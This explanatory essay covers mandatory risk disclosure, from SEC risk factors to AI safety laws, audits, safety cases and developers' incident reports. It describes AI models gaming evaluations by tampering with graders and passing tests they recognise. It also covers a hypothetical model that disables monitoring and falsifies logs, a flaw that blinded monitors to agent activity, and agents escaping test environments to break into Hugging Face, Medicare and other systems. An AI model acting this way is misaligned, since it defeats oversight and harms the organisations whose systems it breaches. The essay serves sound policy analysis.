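Since 2005 most listed American companies have had to describe the main risks to their business in a separate section of the annual report, and to update it each quarter if the risks change materially. This is the closest securities law comes to requiring a judgement of risk. The SEC gives only broad guidance on the content, and a firm doesn't have to say how likely a risk is or how much it might cost.

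The safe harbour had already given firms a reason to write many warnings. A company has some protection if a risk it listed materialises, but it may be sued if it left the risk out. Listing a risk that never materialises does it almost no harm. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in 2013 that the cautionary language had become more and more extensive, partly on lawyers' advice.

Readers learn nothing from a warning that every firm includes. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms face a serious risk of a cyberattack. If all 100 list the risk, a reader who sees the warning still puts the chance that the firm is seriously exposed at 20%. If only the 20 exposed firms and 20 others list it, the reader can put that chance at 50% for a firm that gives the warning and zero for one that doesn't. Every exposed firm gives the warning in both cases, so a regulator who checks only for missing warnings would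 see no difference.

Critics of the requirement have mostly judged the text itself. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a study by the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute, which examined the risk sections of the five largest companies in each of ten industries. The study found most of the sections vague, repetitive and full of boilerplate, with little specific to the company. The sample has only 50 firms, all very large. Such firms may well have the most cautious lawyers, and smaller companies might write more specific warnings.

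Accounting researchers have more often looked for effects on investors, and their results are more favourable. Early work on the requirement found that the sections meaningfully reflected the risks firms faced, and that their content was correlated with firms' market value and the riskiness of their shares. This correlation can arise even if nobody learns anything from the text, because a risky firm may write a long section about dangers investors already know.

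Changes in the text are a better test, since they are more likely to be news. According to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, firms that updated their risk factors had significantly lower market-adjusted share returns around the filing date, so investors seem to have received bad news then. But a quarterly report also contains the firm's accounts, and the lower returns may partly be a reaction to those.

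Investors can buy options as insurance against large movements in a share price. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* uses the variance risk premium, which is the extra amount they pay for that insurance beyond what the expected movements would justify. The premium tends to be higher when investors are unsure how risky a firm is. Firms that changed more of the individual risk factors in their disclosures had a lower premium, which suggests that the new text reduced investors' uncertainty. Tracking individual risks also gave information that counting words did not.

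The two groups of findings are compatible. If a firm copies 40 paragraphs from last year's report and adds one about the loss of a supplier, a critic who reads the whole section will call it boilerplate and be mostly right, but a researcher who measures the reaction to the new paragraph will find that it was informative. The requirement can be useful on average even if it produces a lot of unnecessary text.

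Researchers have a harder time establishing what investors would know without the requirement. The smallest companies are exempt, but they differ from large ones in too many ways to serve as a comparison. Firms also decide when a risk has changed enough to mention, so an informative update is partly voluntary. Even a large reaction to a new warning doesn't show whether the firm described the danger fairly. Japanese researchers could compare a forecast with the year's earnings and with what the firm had told the finance ministry in confidence, but a risk factor gives no probability to compare with later events and has no confidential version.

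## What AI disclosure rules require, and how much of it can be checked

Like the American rule on risk factors, laws on advanced AI make companies describe serious dangers without setting a method for measuring them. They also include requirements which that rule lacks, including confidential reports to a regulator, short deadlines for reporting accidents and, in Illinois, a yearly outside audit.

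California passed the first of the American state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to any company that has trained a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

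A large developer must publish a *framework*, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous and how it uses outsiders to assess the risk. The legislature left the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

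Other information goes only to the government. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers also report serious incidents to the office. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request, but from 2027 it will get a yearly summary of the incidents with names removed.

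New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act is slightly more demanding than California's law because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic and lets a new state office add further reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues regard its audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

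The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice. Those that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each such model, including why they consider its risks acceptable.

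| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Framework; transparency report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Reports to government | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incidents | Same as California | Same, plus the redacted audit | Full framework and model report; incidents |
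| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Statements made in good faith and reasonable | Same as California | Same as California | Fines only for intentional or negligent breaches |
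| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

President Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not itself penalize false reports. A developer that falsely claimed to follow the accord might still break SB 53 if the claim concerned how it manages catastrophic risk.

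### What a false statement can cost

All three state laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer said that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, and sincerely believed it, but had ignored two tests that suggested otherwise, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable. If the developer's own staff privately thought the model could help, the statement wasn't in good faith, even if most outside experts would have agreed with the statement.

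As written, this is stricter than the American safe harbour for company forecasts, because standard warnings don't automatically protect an AI developer. But only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, not shareholders or customers.

The ban on misleading statements also covers some half-truths, such as publishing only the most reassuring result from ten versions of a test. But to enforce the ban in that case, someone first has to find the other nine results.

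The penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while its maximum European penalty would be $600 million. The American caps apply to each violation, but the laws don't specify how to count violations when one report contains several false statements. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers developers below the $500 million threshold, but they face no penalty under these provisions.

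Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger penalties. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed assessments of internal use from the public reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

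To challenge a developer's judgement of risk, the state would have to show what the developer's staff believed, and those staff are the most likely source of evidence. California and Illinois therefore protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates on what the developer has done in response. The protection is fairly narrow because it doesn't cover contractors. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

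### What the auditors will look at

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

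The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, which includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also describes any material deviations and the company's internal controls. On paper, the audit could therefore cover whether a published risk assessment was misleading, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests or make its own estimate of the risk.

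How much an audit of this kind can establish depends mostly on how the developer wrote its framework. If the framework requires a named safety officer to review all test results at least a week before release, an auditor can look for a dated review and see which results the officer had. If it says only that the company will release a model when the risk is acceptable, the auditor can confirm little more than that somebody recorded this conclusion. Because all three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer may prefer the second wording. New York's requirement to describe matters in detail discourages such vague wording, but no law specifies exactly how much detail is enough.

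The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which leaves some of the conflict of interest that Lizzeri's model of certifiers describes. The developer also decides what to redact from the public copy of the audit report. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and the developer has to explain them as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so they may have to ask a court for the full version to judge whether the redactions were justified.

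California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to recognise "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls this a voluntary framework, and under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. They must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to publish what they find about any particular model.

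Assessing risk is more ambitious than assessing compliance, so a voluntary scheme could in principle reveal more than the Illinois audit. Developers have some reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Developers that expect a good result gain more from this, so readers might come to treat the absence of an assessment as a bad sign. But many firms also stay out because of cost or secrecy, as in the standard models of silence.

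A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts an audit covered by the law must join a public register from 2029, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor can't seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier draft would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor can still hope to be hired by the company once the audit is finished.

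The EU code requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Act also lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model for this purpose. None of the three state laws expressly gives the government such powers, and a test result is much easier to check with access to the model than with only the developer's summary of the result.

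### From accidents to acceptable risk

The items that are easiest to verify give readers almost no information about danger. Anyone can check a model's release date or the languages it supports, both of which SB 53 requires developers to disclose. An auditor can also ask outside evaluators to confirm whether they took part. The items readers most want for judging risk range from fairly hard to impossible to verify.

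A death caused by an AI model is fairly hard information, because police, hospitals and the victim's family know about the death whether or not the developer reports it. They may not know that a model was involved, and the developer may dispute whether it contributed materially, but there is at least an event to investigate.

One category of incident is much harder to check. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If a model working inside the company switched off a monitoring tool and then wrote a false entry in the log, nobody outside would notice. The developer would have the only records and would decide whether the episode showed a material increase in risk or was an ordinary software fault.

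The deadlines partly deal with this. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that they hadn't started because its investigation wasn't complete. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois has a similar rule. In those two states, a developer can't extend the deadline just by putting off a formal conclusion.

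California also narrowed what counts as an incident while SB 53 was in the legislature, limiting some categories to cases of actual harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) now has to be reported only if it leads to death or injury. Reports in these categories will be easier to verify, but there will be hardly any of them, and many near misses will go unreported. Because catastrophes are so rare, near misses are probably the best evidence of how likely one is.

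A published summary of test results may omit choices that change the score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt, it will solve about 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each and about 89% with ten. A developer could truthfully report either score. The state laws require the developer to summarise its results but not to give the number of attempts. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models, which makes scores easier to compare but doesn't reveal omitted details. The EU code is more useful here because it requires model reports to include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

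A developer has to interpret test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose its framework treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 60% of a certain kind of task, and the model solves 27 out of 50. That is 54%, but with only 50 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 68%. The developer could truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold, while a more cautious developer with the same result would treat the threshold as crossed. Many thresholds have no number, such as whether a model would give a novice "substantial" help with a weapon, so two experts can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

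The softest item is the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people. That is an average of one death every ten years. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how useful the model is, who benefits, and how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents. No test could settle that judgement, even if an outsider could verify the probability.

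The state laws don't explicitly require a developer to publish this judgement, but they do require it to describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release and to summarise any assessments it made. The EU code does require the judgement, along with the safety margin and the conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. It also requires an updated report if the developer has reason to think the justification has been seriously weakened. But in California, a developer that learns something alarming after release isn't expressly required to revise its transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model.

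An auditor who can't verify a risk assessment can still check whether the published summary matches it. Suppose five experts working for a developer estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four put it below 0.1% while the fifth puts it at 4%. If the public summary says that "experts considered the risk very low", an auditor with the original document can see that the summary leaves out the fifth estimate, but can't tell which expert was right. The state laws mostly allow this kind of check, by creating a record of what the developer thinks about a risk that somebody might later compare with what it told the public.

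### One model, three results

Even a careful outside tester can't always measure a capability with a single reliable number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

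A model cheats on such a test when it passes without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the program that grades its work. The measured time horizon is lowest if the evaluator counts these attempts as failures and highest if it counts them as successes. The evaluator can also treat them in some intermediate way.

Counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, because success usually declines slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, and it cheats in 30% of attempts at every length. Counting those attempts as successes raises its success rate by 30 points at every length, so the rate falls to 50% three doublings later and the time horizon is eight times as long. METR's highest result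 is about 24 times its lowest.

An outsider with METR's records could confirm all three numbers, but a reader would still have to decide which one to use. That depends partly on the danger in question. A reader who wants to know whether the model could do a month of honest research should probably ignore successes that came from cheating, while one who is worried about the model evading its overseers has reason to treat the cheating as a warning sign.

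Accurate reports of the same results can also support opposite conclusions about a threshold, depending on the scoring rule. If a developer's framework required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would be well below the threshold on one scoring rule and well above it on the other two. The developer would have a good claim to have acted reasonably if it had chosen the strictest treatment of cheating before seeing the result, and a weaker claim if it chose afterwards, but a reader of the summary couldn't tell when it had chosen.

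METR didn't regard the June figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. So part of the uncertainty comes from the test having too few long tasks. Adding more might narrow the range, but it wouldn't settle how to treat cheating.

### Taking a safety case apart

A safety case has a *claim*, the *evidence* for it, and an *argument* that connects the two. The table shows a simplified example written for this reference, in which a developer wants to use a model for its internal research and argues that the model couldn't secretly sabotage the work.

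| Part | Example | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of serious sabotage is acceptably low | Who approved the claim and which uses it covers, but not whether the risk is acceptable |
| Argument | Sabotage would require long tasks that the model can't complete without being noticed | Whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether it covers every route to sabotage |
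| Argument | The tests brought out the model's full ability | Partly, by trying to get better results from the same model |
| Evidence | The model failed 45 of 50 sabotage tasks | The score, with access to the model, the tasks and the set-up |
| Evidence | Monitors caught 190 of 200 staged attempts | The records, and the detection rate on new attempts staged by the outsider |
| Evidence | Five experts considered the remaining risk low | What the experts said, but not whether they were right |

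Outsiders can check most of the evidence fairly well, but most of the argument is difficult to verify. For example, the monitors detected 190 of 200 attempts, so an outsider can be reasonably confident that they catch between 91% and 98% of attempts like those. But people staged the attempts, and a model actually trying to avoid detection might use a method that they hadn't thought of. Staging more attempts of the same type would make the measured rate more precise without strengthening the argument.

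A developer can try to make up for a doubtful argument by adding a second one. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But the arguments may share a weakness. If a single flaw with a 5% chance of being present would defeat both, and each still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. The published test scores would look the same in either case, so readers have to rely on someone's judgement that the arguments are independent.

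Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concludes that the risk of misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is very low, but not completely negligible. The company was moderately confident of two main points: that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It didn't consider either point sufficient by itself.

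An outsider with access to the model could repeat many of the tests behind both points. Showing that the points are independent would be harder. A model with dangerous goals might deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to sabotage, in which case the evidence for the second point would depend on the first. Anthropic's other safeguards, such as monitoring, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the company also has to judge how well they would work against a model trying to evade them.

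METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, which makes Anthropic's judgement slightly harder information. But METR was only one reviewer, and it relied on Anthropic for much of what it knew. If five reviewers had examined the same material separately and four had agreed, readers would know much more about how far the conclusion depended on who drew it.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. The state laws' transparency reports come too late for this, because developers publish them only when they release a model. A safety case for training has to begin before the finished model exists, so the developer has to rely on results from earlier or smaller models and on a forecast of what the new one will be able to do.

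This makes a safety case for training harder to check than one for release when the developer writes it, but some of its claims can be checked within months. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will solve no more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks after training, and plans its security on that basis. If the finished model solves 55%, anyone with both the prediction and the test result can see that the developer underestimated the model. A regulator that received the prediction before training began could keep a record of such errors and use it to decide how far to trust the developer's next safety case.

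## Whether the models' conditions hold for AI developers

A regulator can learn from a developer's predictions only if the developer writes down what it really expects. Disclosure models help to judge when it will, but economists built them for firms that report earnings or product quality. Recent formal work on AI addresses related questions but not this one. The model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) includes a duty to disclose, imperfect detection and penalties, but the duty falls on creators, who must label content they made with AI. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is about how to release a dangerous model, not how to report on one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists transparency mandates as a question its simulation could address, but doesn't analyse them. Applying the older models to a developer's judgement of risk is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength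 depends on how closely AI developers meet the models' conditions.

### Who punishes silence

Unraveling starts only if readers think worse of a developer that leaves something out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of which readers do this. It scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they publish about their AI models. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. These patterns are only weak evidence because the index covers so few companies.

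Ordinary users may respond more to how a disclosure looks than to its content. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to AI firms and concludes that, as the share of users grows, firms have a reason to maximise signs of trustworthiness rather than trustworthiness itself.

Investors don't seem very demanding either. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, yet it has raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible stock market listing, which would give it shareholders who could sue over misleading statements. The American safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares, so Anthropic would have to word its predictions carefully. But shareholders bear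 only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they would probably object more to silence about threats to profits than about threats to the public.

A developer that speaks to several audiences at once can be more credible, as in Gigler's model. If it says that its model is exceptionally good at cyberattacks, it impresses some customers but alarms regulators, so it has a reason not to exaggerate in either direction. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber risk. Because that rating reaches both audiences, readers can take it fairly seriously. But nobody is impressed by a model that might escape its developer's control, so developers lack this incentive to be honest about one of the risks that are hardest to verify.

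Skilled job candidates are another audience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made the difference. Amodei says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. AI researchers can probably interpret a system card better than most customers, so their opinion could matter a lot. However, thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

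### What a false statement would cost

California's highest fine is less than half an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. In the models, though, what matters is how much a developer expects to lose by lying compared with how much it gains by being believed.

Suppose a reassuring statement about a new model is worth $2 billion to its developer. In the 100-firm example, readers learn more under a mandate than under discretion only if the expected cost of lying is more than 62.5% of that gain, or $1.25 billion. If outsiders expose one false statement in 20, each exposure would have to cost the developer more than $25 billion. The maximum European fine for a developer of this size, $600 million, is far below that.

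Damage to the developer's reputation would therefore have to provide nearly all of the deterrent, but there is little evidence of how large that damage would be. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. Those losses came from the incident itself, so they don't show what OpenAI would have lost by misleading people about the risk beforehand.

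Employees are the people most likely to expose a lie. SB 53 lets them sue an employer that retaliates against them (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), although private citizens can't sue over the disclosures themselves. The threat of exposure is weaker than it could have been, because late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of employees who qualify for this protection (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

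Developers can also make their claims harder to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes companies that publish a lot of documentation but restrict outside testing through their contracts. Cohere's terms of use limit benchmarking, for example. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, a decision that press reports linked to benchmarking. If a contract forbids readers from rerunning a test, the published score is soft information for them, even though the test is repeatable.

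### Good reasons for silence

In the models, discretion is most valuable when a fair number of firms have innocent reasons for silence. AI developers have some, since a detailed account of how an AI model broke out of a test environment could help an attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* describes earlier work on software flaws in which publishing a flaw protects only the users who install the update, while showing attackers how to exploit everyone else. But as AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers will discover them whether or not anyone publishes them, so this reason for silence may weaken.

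Trade secrets are another reason. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued over it in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. A developer might make this argument to avoid scrutiny, but it could also be true, since competitors would learn something from a list of a rival's data sources.

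Both reasons apply much more to evidence than to conclusions. A developer can say that it considers a risk acceptable without revealing any software flaws or datasets. Staying silent about that conclusion therefore already looks suspicious, so a duty to state it might add little. Developers have better excuses for withholding the test details and internal records that readers would need to judge that conclusion.

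### What developers know about their own models

Most of the disclosure models assume that a manager either knows the truth or knows that he doesn't. But an AI developer may mistakenly believe that an AI system is safe, partly because AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency. A harmless model always passes a test, and a dangerous one would normally pass only 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to about 1%. But if a dangerous model often recognises the test and so passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8%. The published result is the same in both cases, and the developer may not know which case it is in.

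Developers' tests have missed serious problems. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of a model called Hacker-Opus that strongly tended to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, did not detect severe misalignment in it. A developer that relied on those tests alone could have published a reassuring statement in good faith.

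Anthropic also didn't fully know how well it was monitoring its own models, and a penalty for lying can't correct this kind of error. METR found that changing a single software setting caused the company's systems to misclassify the activity of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. This made monitors much less likely to examine the agent's work. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

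### The 100-firm example with statements about acceptable risk

In the 100-firm example, the good firms would correspond to developers whose risk is acceptable and the bad firms to developers whose risk is not. A mandate requires each developer to say which it is. A developer could hardly admit that the risk was unacceptable and then release the model, so it would lose most of the value of the release by confessing. In the original example, the loss from confessing led every bad firm to lie when the cost of lying was 40. But several of the inputs are unknown for AI developers.

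| Input | In the example | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share whose risk is unacceptable | Half | Unknown, and experts disagree about what is acceptable |
| Expected cost of a false claim, compared with the gain | 40% | Unknown, though American fines probably contribute much less than 1% |
| Share with innocent reasons for silence | 60% | Unknown, and probably lower for conclusions than for evidence |
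| Share that know their own risk | All | Unknown, but probably well below all |
| Permitted statements | "Good" or "bad" | Almost any wording |

Disclosure could be much less informative if developers don't know their own risk. Suppose that half of the 50 bad developers sincerely believe they are good. Even if penalties prevented every lie, readers would hear the same claim from 50 good developers and 25 mistaken ones. Informativeness under the mandate would be about 833, a third of its value if every developer knew the truth. Tests that discover risks could therefore help readers more than heavier penalties would.

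Developers' freedom to choose their wording makes the mandate less dangerous but also less useful. The American state laws don't require a "yes" or "no" answer, so a developer can describe its procedures without stating a clear conclusion. Readers would then learn little more than they do from silence, as with boilerplate.

Readers also know more about AI developers than investors know about the firms in the example. There are far fewer than a hundred large developers, and some published risk assessments before any law required them. Readers can compare each developer's new reports with its old ones instead of treating all reassuring claims alike, so the current American rules seem more likely to produce statements that readers learn little from than to leave readers knowing much less than before. A law that forced every developer to give a one-word verdict would be more likely to cause the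 loss of information in the example.

### What developers have disclosed so far

The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method may explain much of this rise and fall. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led the companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. For 2025 they changed many of the items, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also raised the standard for several. They added new companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six of the companies scored, including Anthropic.

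Individual companies' scores also fell between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 6 or fewer. The stricter items affect this comparison too, but some information did disappear. AI21 Labs published its computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Index covers training data and economic effects as well as safety, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company hides its risks. Companies generally published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. The 2025 edition also came out before the state laws took effect, so it can't show whether mandates crowd out voluntary disclosure. If a later edition showed that companies had stopped publishing items that no law requires but still published the required ones, that could be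 evidence of crowding out.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards, and that the safety test results they publish are often too vague to guide policy. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 5% with them. Readers who see only the 5% can't tell how much depends on the safeguards, which an attacker might get around, while those who see only the 60% would think the product more dangerous than it is for ordinary users.

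A company can also leave out something it promised. In its May 2026 governance framework, published to comply with SB 53, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI published none of these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

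OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did publish test results under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. If the Midas Project's accusation is right, three violations could cost OpenAI up to $3 million.

This dispute shows why a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder. Because OpenAI chose four categories and three levels, an outsider could notice that the levels were missing. One dispute doesn't prove that developers are writing defensively, but it would be a bad sign if they removed specific commitments from later frameworks.

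### Two disclosures of bad news

Developers have also volunteered very bad news. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Charnock and colleagues explain that badly configured test environments had left the models connected to the internet and Anthropic hadn't noticed the incidents at first. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to announce the incidents publicly, because the law keeps incident reports confidential.

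The announcement came after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, much as other banks reported their bad loans after Citibank did. Once one developer reports such an incident, people ask whether the others have had any. Anthropic may also have expected the three organisations to find out eventually. This would fit the pattern Hummel and colleagues describe, in which firms are more likely to volunteer extremely bad news than moderately bad news.

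OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government about an intrusion into a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released by an Australian minister. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July.) The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

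OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. California's usual 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, although the state's law might not have covered an incident that injured nobody.

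OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

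In most of the models, a manager would hide bad news that nobody else was likely to discover. OpenAI reported the breach, though late, perhaps because it feared a worse reaction if an employee revealed it. Other developers may now be less willing to report, because Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But he also criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government, so developers could instead conclude that they should report sooner.

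They could also conclude that they should search less for past incidents. The week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, so two days of searching cost more than California's highest fine. By then it had notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic said it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. A company that didn't look would have nothing to report, so readers can't compare the two companies' records without knowing how thoroughly each searched.

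### What supporters and critics say about mandates

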